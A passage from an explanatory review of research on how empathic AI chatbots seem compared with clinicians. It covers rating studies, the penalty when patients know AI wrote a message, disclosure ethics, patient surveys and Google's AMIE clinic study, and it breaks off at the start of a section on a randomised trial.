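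The reviewers judged six studies to be at serious risk of bias and the other nine at moderate risk. Seven studies used hand-picked questions, which may have favoured either the chatbots or the clinicians. In some, a human expert checked the AI's answers and blocked unsafe ones, so the ratings partly reflected the expert's work.

Only one study used the CARE Measure. People with multiple sclerosis rated answers to four common questions from patients' emails, and GPT-3.5's answers scored 1.38 points out of 50 higher than neurologists' answers. The SMD was 0.15, the smallest of all the results in AI's favour, which converts to a 54% chance that the AI answer would score higher. The 1.38-point difference is also smaller than the 2.1-point gap between face-to-face and telephone consultations in Scotland. The CARE Measure was designed for consultations, so it may not suit a few paragraphs of text,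 but the result suggests that single questions about empathy can make the gap look bigger than it would seem to patients.

The two dermatology studies differ from the rest for reasons that may have little to do with the specialty. In one, physicians who rated the answers clearly favoured the dermatologists, but lay raters favoured them only slightly, by a margin that could be due to chance. In the other, researchers counted empathic remarks in live chats. The dermatologists made more of them overall, although the AI, Google's Med-PaLM 2, made more remarks that showed compassion. Nobody had instructed it to be empathic, but most of the other chatbots had no such instruction either, so this can't fully explain why it made fewer empathic remarks overall.

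### Longer answers, and what fills them

In the Reddit study, the physicians' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211. Some of the chatbot's advantage may come from length, because 52 words leave little room to acknowledge someone's fear, explain a risk and say what to do next.

One study in Howcroft and colleagues' review tested whether answer length explains the gap in empathy ratings, using full and brief ChatGPT answers to questions about breast reconstruction. Medical students rated the full answers as more empathic than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues. The brief answers also scored higher than the clinicians', but the difference was not significant (p = 0.125). The study was too small to show whether length explains nearly all of the gap or little of it.

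Muthukumar (2025), in *Empathy AI in healthcare*, also found that longer replies typically received higher compassion ratings. Thirty people rated replies to nine scenarios, some of them medical. ChatGPT and Claude each averaged 4.1 out of 5, while healthcare professionals averaged 2.6. The professionals were filling in an online form for a modest payment, so they had little incentive to write at length.

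Length is more than a bias, though, because a full explanation gives a patient more than two lines do. A doctor typing 40 words a minute would need over five minutes to write 211 words, while a chatbot needs a few seconds. In real care, this speed would be an advantage of AI, provided the extra words are accurate and the patient wants to read them.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, looked at what the extra words contain. Trained students, who didn't know a chatbot was involved, coded 65 of the original Reddit exchanges. The biggest difference was that the physicians seemed more rushed. ChatGPT's answers more often referred back to what the person had written, used collaborative language, encouraged follow-up, recognised feelings and gave reassurance. The physicians gave more direct orders, but used about as much jargon as ChatGPT.

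Ruben and colleagues also asked 1,454 American adults to imagine being the patient and rate one answer each. These readers found ChatGPT's answers more empathic too, so the original result was not limited to the five clinicians who rated answers for their own paper. The size of the difference is less clear, because the paper gives ChatGPT an overall average of 3.25 out of 5 but averages of 3.30 and 3.65 in the two groups that read its answers. An overall average can't normally be lower than both group averages.

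Chatbots also seem to earn these scores with much the same kind of reply each time. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues analysed 3,265 replies from six AI models and 1,290 from people. They sorted the language into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing and validating feelings, and found that the AI replies followed a highly formulaic sequence. A formula can still comfort a frightened patient, and doctors also learn formulas for breaking bad news.

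### Is there better evidence from 2026?

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter and colleagues, 2026), a second meta-analysis, included ten studies and pooled four, with an SMD of 1.02 in favour of AI (95% interval 0.44 to 1.60). This is consistent with the first meta-analysis but adds little to it, because three of the four pooled studies are also in Howcroft and colleagues' pool. The fourth, by Yan and colleagues, compared ChatGPT with gastroenterologists on questions about inflammatory bowel disease and found almost identical empathy scores, 3.98 and 3.95 out of 5.

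The figure of 1.02 is also hard to reproduce. Howcroft and colleagues give SMDs of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15 for the three shared studies. With zero for the fourth, the unweighted average is about 0.6, so the two teams must have calculated or weighted the results differently. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that they had to estimate the spread of scores in some studies. They also report an odds ratio of about 9.8 for the Reddit result, but that is the ratio of the two percentages, and the actual odds ratio is about 17.

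Tests of newer models are more useful than another average of older results, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations out of date. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) again used r/AskDocs, this time with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four doctors on the research team rated answers to 50 questions, and the forum physicians' replies again received more negative ratings for empathy than the AI answers. GPT-5 scored lower than Gemini. The team was testing a rating scheme and warns against using the forum replies as a benchmark for physicians' performance.

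Real patients rated GPT-5's explanations as less empathic than their doctors' when the texts were about the same length. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues, 2025), 129 patients at an eye emergency unit in Croatia received two written explanations to take home, one by the treating doctor and one by GPT-5 from the same clinical facts. The researchers used the same layout for both, aimed for 130 to 150 words, and did not tell patients which was which. Patients gave the doctors' texts an average of 4.30 out of 5 for empathy and GPT-5's texts 3.97. The standardised mean difference (SMD) is about 0.46 in the doctors' favour, so a random doctor's text would have a 63% chance of scoring higher than a random GPT-5 text.

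That trial avoided several weaknesses of the forum studies, but it may have put the AI at a disadvantage. The researchers asked GPT-5 for a warm tone but also required it to follow a fixed list of headings, use only facts from the record and leave out any closing remark. The patients had also just met the doctor, whose text may have echoed their conversation. They did not clearly prefer the more empathic text: 36% preferred the doctor's, 33% preferred GPT-5's and the rest had no preference.

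In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), 30 health professionals rated explanations about end-of-life care in intensive care. They rated AI's and physicians' texts about equally empathic, with about 42% and 43% of ratings at 4 or higher, compared with 85% for AI drafts that a physician had revised. These were proxy raters judging invented scenarios, but the result suggests that a clinician's editing can add warmth as well as catch errors.

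People with cancer favoured AI in a more evenly matched comparison. Each participant saw two short empathic statements about having cancer, one by AI and one by a palliative care physician, written to the same instructions, according to a copy of the study's registry entry on the website Syfrah (2025). Veeva's *Patient preferences in empathetic communication by AI vs human authorship* lists 202 participants, about half of whom knew which statement was which. CAPC's *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, a September 2026 news item from an American palliative care organisation, reports that 72.4% preferred the AI statements.

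The statements were about equally long, so length can't explain that result. Tone might, because the AI's wording was uniformly positive and the physicians' was more negative. Someone with cancer might understandably prefer the more hopeful wording, but that wouldn't show that it helps more in a conversation about dying, because palliative care physicians sometimes have to name what the patient is afraid of.

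The empathy of spoken AI answers is still largely untested. Neither meta-analysis found a study that compared how empathic a talking AI and a clinician sounded. In a trial at a hospital reception desk, software read the AI's answers aloud, but raters judged empathy from written transcripts. Howcroft and colleagues suggest testing telephone consultations next, since these make up about a quarter of GP appointments in the UK. A spoken chatbot would have to handle pauses and interruptions, and a patient may hear hesitation or false cheerfulness that a reader would miss.

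### Have doctors become easy to beat?

The AI's advantage seems to depend heavily on how well the humans wrote. These are average ratings on five-point scales from five studies. The figures for Yan and Armbruster come from Richter and colleagues. Armbruster compared GPT-4 with a panel of physicians on questions from the public.

| Study | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Muthukumar | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Armbruster | 4.18 | 2.70 |
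| Ruben and colleagues | 3.25 | 2.60 |
| Yan | 3.98 | 3.95 |
| Samardzic and colleagues | 3.97 | 4.30 |

The questions and raters differed, so the rows are only loosely comparable, but four of the five AI averages are close to 4, while the human averages range from 2.6 to 4.3. Chatbots' answers appear to be consistently fairly empathic, while people's answers are sometimes more empathic and often much less so.

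Clinicians get better empathy ratings from patients they have met. *How empathic is your healthcare practitioner?* (Howick, Steinkopf and colleagues, 2017) pooled CARE scores from 64 groups of patients in 15 countries. The mean was 40.5, or just over "very good" on each item. Physicians averaged 39.7, while allied health professionals, such as physiotherapists, averaged 45.3. These scores are hard to reconcile with the finding that 4.6% of physicians' forum answers seemed empathic, unless doctors behave quite differently on the forum or readers judge text more harshly than patients judge a visit.

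Average empathy scores were 42.6 where consultations lasted at least ten minutes and 34.9 where they were shorter. National differences in care, or in how generously patients fill in questionnaires, could account for much of this gap, rather than consultation length. Five of the nine groups with short consultations were in Hong Kong, which had the lowest scores of the countries compared. The only British group among the nine, whose consultations averaged nine and a half minutes, had a mean score of 43.8.

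In *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, Howick (2025) argues that AI is succeeding because health systems have made doctors work like machines. Doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and electronic records, they have to follow set protocols, and at least a third of GPs report burnout. Howick argues that exhausted people struggle to stay empathic. The proposed remedy is again to have computers do the clerical work, rather than have chatbots provide the empathy.

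This may explain why some clinics feel cold, but the comparisons with chatbots are weak evidence for it. Volunteers on Reddit have no forms or protocol, yet their answers still averaged 52 words. They may have been tired from their day jobs, or they may have thought forum users wanted short, factual answers. A better test would compare chatbots with the same clinicians when they are rushed and when they have time. The essay also overstates the evidence by describing the raters as using validated tools, since only those in the multiple sclerosis study did.

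### Kind wording and good care

In 2019 the Topol Review, which the UK government commissioned to plan for new technology in the health service, called empathy and compassion skills that AI could not replicate. If empathy here means writing replies that readers find empathic, the ratings show that AI can do it, often better than a hurried doctor. But most of these readers did not know whether a reply came from AI or a doctor, and the review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people tend to rate the same words lower when they think AI wrote them.

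Proxy raters can judge only whether an answer sounds as if its writer understood the patient, so Howcroft and colleagues go too far when they conclude that written AI care is unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy.

High ratings from patients also don't show that the advice is safe, so they can't replace a check of the content. In Armbruster's study, physicians judged a few of ChatGPT's answers to be potentially harmful, but patients still rated those answers highly. The physicians found more such problems in the human experts' answers, so this isn't a reason to prefer doctors. More empathic answers also aren't always more useful. In a Chinese study of questions about autism, ChatGPT scored higher for empathy, but raters found the physicians' answers more useful and preferred them more often (47% against 35%).

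None of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed showed whether a more empathic answer improved anyone's health. The American back pain cohort allows a rough estimate. If an extra 0.87 standard deviations of perceived empathy from a chatbot had the same association with pain as doctors' perceived empathy had in that cohort, it would correspond to about 0.14 points less pain on a ten-point scale. There is no good reason yet to assume that the association is the same for chatbots.

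There is even less evidence on relationships, because nearly every study rated a single answer. Yan's raters, who read excerpts from longer consultations, found ChatGPT less empathic than the gastroenterologists and worse overall, perhaps because it missed cues from one message to the next. Ruben and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's phrases may have scored well partly because patients seldom hear them from doctors. If so, the same phrases may sound less kind to someone with a long illness who reads them every week.

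## Does AI's kindness survive when patients know its source?

People usually rate a message as less empathic when they believe AI wrote it, even if the words are identical. The drop in ratings is small, and two studies found that it was smaller than the advantage of AI's wording. Doctors who say they use AI also seem less warm and less competent, at least to people who have never met them.

### Same words, different author

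Most of chatbots' high empathy ratings came from readers who didn't know the source. To test how knowing the source affects ratings, researchers give everyone the same text and randomly vary who they say wrote it. Comparing openly AI-written answers with openly human ones wouldn't isolate this effect, because the answers also differ in length, tone and content. When the text is identical, any difference in ratings beyond chance must come from what readers believe about the source, and this difference is called the AI label effect.

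*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two such experiments, with 2,280 participants in total. Participants read four short exchanges in which someone asked an online health service about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. The researchers told one group that a doctor had written the answers, another that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor and AI had worked together. All the answers were ChatGPT drafts that a physician had edited, so only the third description was true.

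In the first experiment, readers rated the answers as more empathic when they were labelled as a doctor's rather than an AI's (standardized mean difference 0.27, 95% interval 0.12 to 0.42). This difference implies a 58% chance that a random reader who believed a doctor wrote the answers would rate them more empathic than a random reader who believed a chatbot did. The AI label lowered perceived reliability by about as much (0.28), but readers found the answers equally easy to understand under either label.

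Readers who were told that a doctor and AI had worked together gave no better ratings than those who were told that AI had worked alone. That is discouraging for AI-drafted replies, which clinics defend by saying that a clinician checks them.

The second experiment, in a sample chosen to represent the UK population, found the same pattern. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice when they thought AI was involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. This bears on the third step of the worry, that less empathy leads patients to follow treatment less faithfully. But participants were imagining someone else's problem, and they also thought the advice less reliable, which is reason enough not to follow it. Still, when the researchers offered a link to the invented service, similar shares of the AI group (18.5%) and the doctor group (19.3%) saved it.

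### Understanding survives better than caring

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants shared their own emotional situations and read AI-written replies that the researchers attributed to either a person or AI. When participants believed that a person had replied, they found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it.

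Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first of these studies as a class project. Participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while another participant or an AI supposedly wrote back. With 272 people and a newer AI model, Zhao found an SMD of 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original study. Replies labelled as AI still received an average rating above 8 out of 10, so the label only slightly lowered a high rating.

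Labelling a reply as AI-written seems to matter most when its empathy goes beyond understanding. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, Rubin's team prompted the AI to emphasise different kinds of empathy. When a reply focused on understanding the person's feelings, people rated it almost the same whether it was labelled as human or AI. When it emphasised sharing those feelings or caring about the person, they rated it higher if they thought a human had written it. Zhao found a similar split. Telling patients that a reply came from a chatbot may therefore take little away from an accurate summary of their worries, but more from a claim to share their sadness.

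One explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, is that people value empathy partly because the person offering it gives up time and energy, as a friend does by sitting through a difficult conversation. A chatbot makes no such sacrifice. This explanation fits the split between understanding and caring, and it fits what people did when Rubin's team let them choose between an immediate AI reply and a slower human one. Many waited for the human, and some waited just for a person to read what they had written, without replying.

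The effort empathy takes doesn't explain why people also found AI-labelled medical advice less reliable. A better explanation is "uniqueness neglect", the belief that algorithms are worse than people at accounting for a patient's particular circumstances. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* credits the idea to Longoni and colleagues. If this explanation is right, patients might find a chatbot's advice more reliable if it showed which of their details it had used, but saying that it cares would probably make no difference.

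A preference for human empathy also matters less when no human is available, as may be the case for the man with headaches at midnight. The Association for Psychological Science article cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

### Is the penalty bigger than the advantage?

If AI's wording gains more than its label loses, openly AI-written messages could still come out ahead. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, measured both effects using advice to a friend facing a break-up. They took 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4. Whoever had really written the texts, they told some readers that the author was human, told others that it was AI, and gave the rest no information. The 641 people in their first experiment gave these average ratings out of 5:

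| Rating | Human text, human label | AI text, human label | AI text, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.64 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Detects the friend's feelings | 3.58 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Seems to share those feelings | 3.46 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Wants to engage empathically | 3.96 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

Openly AI-written advice beat openly human advice on everything except seeming to share the friend's feelings.

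Festor and colleagues conclude that evidence of a bias against AI-labelled text is limited, because none of the label's effects met their strict threshold for significance (p < 0.01). But for the AI texts, the gap between the human and AI labels was about 0.23 standard deviations on three of the four ratings, close to the 0.27 for medical advice. This looks more like a small effect that the experiment couldn't confirm than no effect. The researchers had also picked the texts that earlier readers found most human-sounding, so some participants may not have believed the AI label. Others apparently missed it, since the researchers excluded 288 of the original 931 participants for failing to recall their instructions. This suggests that many patients would miss a line of small print under a clinic's message.

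*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) had a similar result for medical messages. The study surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory group at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, who read invented exchanges about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Either doctors or GPT-3.5 had written the reply, and a separate note attributed it to a clinician, to AI or to nobody.

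AI's wording raised satisfaction by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, and the feeling of being cared for by 0.43. Naming AI rather than a clinician as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.22). The researchers found no sign that the two effects interacted, so adding them gives a rough estimate: an openly AI-written reply would score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than an openly human-written one. The drop from naming AI was not detectably larger when the message was about possible cancer, although the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

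These results depend on AI having the better wording. At the Croatian eye unit, patients found their own doctors' unlabelled texts more empathic than GPT-5's, and labels would probably have widened the gap.

### When the doctor admits to using AI

AI can also affect how people see the doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults fictional advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, and the others didn't mention AI. On average, participants rated the doctor's empathy 4.00 out of 5 when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.80 for administrative AI, 3.82 for diagnostic AI and 3.72 for AI in treatment. The standardized mean differences ranged from 0.22 to 0.34. Participants also rated doctors who used AI as less competent and less trustworthy,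 and were less willing to book an appointment with them.

The penalty for administrative AI is surprising, because AI scribes are meant to let doctors pay more attention to patients. It also conflicts with the Emory surveys, in which patients rated visits with a scribe no worse than other visits. Some of those patients may not have known about the scribe. They had also just seen the doctor, whereas people looking at an advertisement have very little else to judge by.

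In October 2026, a follow-up study by Reis, Choi and colleagues, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, introduced the term "AI-use penalty". In the study, 1,030 American adults rated advertisements for doctors who either used AI for diagnosis and treatment or "never" used it. Participants saw the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent (SMDs of roughly 0.39 and 0.47, calculated from the published test statistics), and were less willing to follow their treatment plans (about 0.57). The doctor's age, gender and race made no clear difference to the penalty.

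These gaps are larger than those from 2025, but they were measured against a different baseline. The researchers used a doctor who "never uses AI" because people may make different assumptions about a doctor who doesn't mention it. However, people may like a promise never to use AI, which could account for part of the gap. Averaging each participant's ratings of three doctors also makes the ratings less variable, which inflates the SMD. In practice, a doctor who uses AI can either mention it or say nothing, so the 2025 study is the better guide to how much disclosure lowers ratings.

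Doctors may also hesitate because of what colleagues will think. In an experiment reported by Medical Economics (2025), 276 clinicians rated doctors who relied on generative AI for a treatment decision as less skilled and less competent. They also rated doctors lower for using AI only to verify a decision, but by a smaller margin.

Telling patients about AI gets harder when the AI disagrees with the doctor. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, a Pennsylvania State University news release (Tutella, 2026), describes an experiment in which 135 American adults had a short online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex". Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed. Agreement made the doctor's assessment seem more credible, while disagreement made the medical question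 seem more uncertain and the doctor seem lazier.

But Dr. Alex was a chatbot, which the researchers had told to play a human doctor because real doctors couldn't practically give so many people the same experience. The effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex relatively human-like. The researchers couldn't randomly assign that impression, so those participants may have differed from the others in other ways too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how patients would judge a doctor they know.

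If the result holds for real doctors, it gives them a reason not to mention when an AI disagrees with them, which is when a patient might most want to know. The researchers suggest that doctors explain the disagreement, for example by saying that the AI learned mostly from white Western patients and may not suit this one. They also suggest a softer approach, where the doctor says that one of their tools has raised some points worth exploring. The first is more honest because it tells the patient that the AI disagreed and what that might mean.

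### Why surveys of comfort disagree

Surveys from 2026 seem to contradict one another about whether the public accepts AI in healthcare. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey weighted to represent American adults. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports another American survey from November. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (Zhou, Hoda and Ling, 2026) reports an online survey of 275 Australians.

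| Survey | Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Handler and colleagues | Comfortable with healthcare providers using AI | About 25% |
| Handler and colleagues | A provider would explain my care plan better than a chatbot | 88.4% |
| Thompson | Comfortable with AI weighing in on care if humans keep oversight | "Most" |
| Zhou and colleagues | High or very high trust in AI in healthcare | 16.4% |
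| Zhou and colleagues | AI will improve the quality of healthcare | 60.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Worried that AI errors could put my health at risk | 62.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | More comfortable if my doctor reviewed AI summaries first | 88.0% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording. The majority in the November survey depends on human oversight, a condition missing from the 25% question. The 88.0% figure comes from a comparison, so even someone who distrusts AI completely could agree with the statement. Among the same Australians, a majority expected AI to improve care and a majority worried about its errors, so reporting only one of these results could make the group seem keen or afraid.

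Neutral answers also make the findings harder to interpret. Nearly a third of the Americans whom Handler and colleagues describe were neutral about their provider using AI, and roughly four in ten were uncomfortable. It would therefore be accurate to report either that three-quarters weren't comfortable with it or that most didn't object.

Survey results also depend on who answers. In the same survey, 46.3% of college graduates favoured doctors using AI for second opinions, compared with 14.6% of people without a high school diploma. In the Australian sample, 71% had at least a bachelor's degree.

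Doctors may underestimate how comfortable their patients are with AI. In *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, which appears to describe the November survey, Yesil (2026) reports that only 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, about 20 percentage points below the share of patients who said they were.

The surveys suggest that a doctor's involvement reassures people, but in the 2024 experiments, advice labelled as coming from a doctor and AI did no better than advice labelled as coming from AI alone. One likely reason is that the Australians compared reviewed and unreviewed summaries directly, whereas each person in the experiments saw only one label. Someone who sees only "doctor and AI" may compare it with an ordinary doctor and notice the AI. Reis and colleagues also cite a study in which people trusted the combination more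 after being assured that humans would make the final decision, so vaguely mentioning teamwork may not be enough to reassure them.

General attitudes also poorly predict how people react to a particular text. The Australians strongly preferred an AI-written consultation summary to a clinician's for empathy and overall usefulness, and were barely better than chance at telling which was which. Patients will usually have to rely on the clinic to tell them whether AI wrote something.

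### Should clinicians tell patients?

A clinic that doesn't tell patients AI drafts its messages gets slightly better ratings, but patients may feel betrayed if they find out. Suppose the man with headaches gets a kind message asking how he is coping since his wife left. He thanks his doctor at the next appointment, and she doesn't remember sending it. He may start to doubt her earlier messages too, and tell her less. The experiments on medical advice and portal messages can't measure that reaction, because participants learned the supposed source at the start or not at all.

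In the Duke study, labelling a reply as AI-written lowered patients' satisfaction by only 0.09 points out of 5 compared with leaving it unlabelled. Patients were about as satisfied with unlabelled replies as with those labelled as a clinician's, and Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, a clinic that doesn't disclose its use of AI benefits from patients' false belief that a person wrote the reply.

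That benefit may not last. Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected AI had helped write a supposedly human reply rated it less empathic, although Zhao's smaller study couldn't confirm this. As AI drafting spreads, patients could also start to suspect doctors who write every word themselves. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, told ScienceBlog that "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow". Reliable labels showing when AI was used could protect doctors' own messages from suspicion.

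The main ethical argument for disclosure, which doesn't depend on ratings, is that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including where a message came from. Cavalier and colleagues make this argument and add that hiding the source would worsen an existing imbalance of power. They also cite the White House's AI Bill of Rights, which recommends telling people when an automated system is in use. That document is only guidance, and a clinic's legal duties depend on where it operates.

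The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom they also cite, supports transparency in principle but doubts it is simple to achieve. A bare notice may mean little to patients, while a full account of the technology and its risks may overwhelm them. These problems are a good reason to improve the notice rather than omit it. Clinics could also let each patient choose whether to be told, though Cavalier and colleagues think this would be hard to manage.

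The wording of the notice needs care. Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 patients to rank five notices. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". This is accurate if Dr. T. shaped the message, but it overstates the attention she gave the patient if she only glanced at a draft and pressed send. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary from November 2026, argues that disclosure should be "policy, not etiquette", and that researchers should track how it changes trust over time.

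Patients may get used to AI, but the evidence that this will shrink the penalty is mixed. In Handler and colleagues' survey, 36.6% of people who had used AI for healthcare trusted it a lot or a great deal to interpret test results, compared with 10.4% of those who hadn't. Experience may build trust, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to try it. But the 2026 advertisement study found a larger penalty among people under 45, who are probably more familiar with AI, though that analysis was unplanned. Zhao's larger effect in late 2025 also gives no sign that the penalty is fading, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest decline.

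Familiarity with the doctor may matter more. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI, and some saw it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. Their trust rested partly on relationships built over years. People may not react the way they say they would in a focus group, but the advertisement studies aren't evidence against these answers, because every doctor in those studies was a stranger.

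## What happens when real patients are cared for with AI?

In a randomised trial in China, patients who talked to a chatbot before seeing a hospital specialist had shorter consultations but found the specialist more attentive. In another trial, symptoms of depression and anxiety improved more in people who used a therapy chatbot than in people on a waiting list. There is much less evidence on whether AI does these jobs as well as a person would, or on how it affects physical health.

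A chatbot can interview patients before they see a clinician, do work that staff would otherwise do, or deliver the treatment itself. Patients still see a clinician after an interview, but they may see nobody if a chatbot delivers their treatment. Good results from chatbot interviews are therefore weak evidence that patients would do well with less human care.

### Google's chatbot in a Boston clinic

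Google built the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a chatbot, to take medical histories and suggest diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked with real patients at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in *The Lancet* in October.

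Each patient typed messages to AMIE on a computer up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about the problem, gave a summary for the patient to correct, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor then received the transcript and a summary. A different physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk, became distressed by the AI or asked to stop. Afterwards, this physician talked to the patient and corrected any of AMIE's mistakes.

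According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), 114 patients enrolled and 98 completed both the chat and the appointment. Every patient used the chatbot, AMIE, so the researchers did not randomise anyone.

Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and were still better after they saw the doctor. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, and in 57% of those visits they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews with 20 patients, many called AMIE empathic and human-like and said its plain language made them feel understood. Some found it less intimidating than a clinician.

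The ten doctors who had seen the most patients in the study also gave interviews. They said patients arrived with their thoughts in order, so the doctors could check a history instead of collecting one from scratch. They felt they built rapport faster and had more of the visit left for advice. AI could plausibly make care more personal in this way, even if the AI itself isn't especially kind.

*Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) is a Google blog post by one of the study's senior authors. The word "could" is fair, but the study is poor evidence that AI did improve these relationships, because it had no comparison group of similar patients who saw their doctors without AMIE. The survey after the appointment asked about the visit's efficiency and attitudes to AI, not about the doctor's empathy.

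Even the improvement in attitudes to AI is hard to attribute to AMIE. Patients filled in the second questionnaire after the supervising physician had talked to them and cleared up any confusion, so some of the improvement may have come from that conversation. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them more comfortable with the chatbot than they would have been alone.

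Doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, but for 16 of those they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's material. They reported that AMIE helped in 33 of the remaining 44, or about a third of all visits. For the other 54 visits, there is no information on whether it helped. Many patients also dropped out before their interview, so the researchers began interviewing patients straight after the chat, when they couldn't yet say how it had affected their appointment.

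### Patients gave AMIE lower marks than doctors did

Physicians and patients both rated AMIE on showing empathy, understanding concerns, addressing concerns and looking after the patient's welfare. The physicians gave higher ratings on all four. The eight physicians were proxy raters who read transcripts, and all were co-authors of the paper. The patients' ratings were mostly favourable, but lower than those from actors who played patients in Google's earlier studies.

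This is a reason for caution about the comparisons of written answers, in which people other than the patient gave most of the ratings. If outsiders also overrate chatbots' empathy in those studies, the chatbots' true advantage over clinicians may be smaller than it looks. But outsiders might overrate clinicians just as much, and the AMIE study can't settle this because its patients did not rate a human interviewer on the same questions.

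Patients were also wary of AMIE in a way that empathy scores alone wouldn't measure. Fewer than half felt it would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy, though most would have been happy to use it again. A patient may find a chatbot kind and still hold back something embarrassing because he doesn't know who will read it.

### How safe was it?

The supervisors never had to stop a chat, which is encouraging, but 100 completed chats are too few to rule out a rare danger. If 3% of chats needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would still be about 5% (0.97^100). The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, so a 3% rate would amount to about 44 visits.

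The supervisors also stepped in during some chats. The preprint counted only three, including one where a supervisor corrected AMIE's claim that a patient's past operation was still to come, but Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* later reported that AMIE made something up in one chat and that five needed extra clinical information. A doctor later rated another chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis, which made the patient anxious. A doctor seeing the patient in person might also have mentioned cancer, but could have seen the patient's reaction and explained straight away how likely it was.

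Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study "cannot tell us how safe or effective this approach would be" without that oversight. She is right, and the need for oversight also limits the case for AI as a way to save doctors' time. Each chat took up a qualified physician's time from beginning to end, so the study used more human attention than an ordinary visit.

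The patients were not typical either. The researchers offered each patient $25 to chat with AMIE, and raised the offer to $50 when recruitment was slow. About 140 people agreed by telephone to take part, roughly one for every ten urgent visits. They needed a laptop or desktop computer and English as their main language, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. People who dislike the idea of telling a machine about their symptoms probably said no.

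The study also excluded anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. This matters a great deal for a question about empathy, and the exclusion was hard to enforce. Two people had to leave the study during the chat, one because of a pregnancy and one because of a mental health problem, and neither had booked for the reason they really wanted to discuss. The man with headaches could have enrolled because headaches were his stated complaint, but the researchers might have had to remove him if the conversation had turned to the more important subject of his separation.

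Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and many of its authors work for Google. This makes an independent repeat desirable but doesn't justify dismissing the results. The paper includes some results that are unflattering to AMIE. For example, physicians who did not know which plans were AMIE's judged the doctors' plans more practical and better value.

The researchers checked patients' records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis, but they did not measure health outcomes. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 of 98 cases, and its first suggestion matched in 55. But the doctors could read the list before making their own diagnosis, and 52 of the final diagnoses were based on clinical judgement without a confirming test. Some of the agreement could therefore come from doctors following AMIE.

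### A randomised trial before specialist visits

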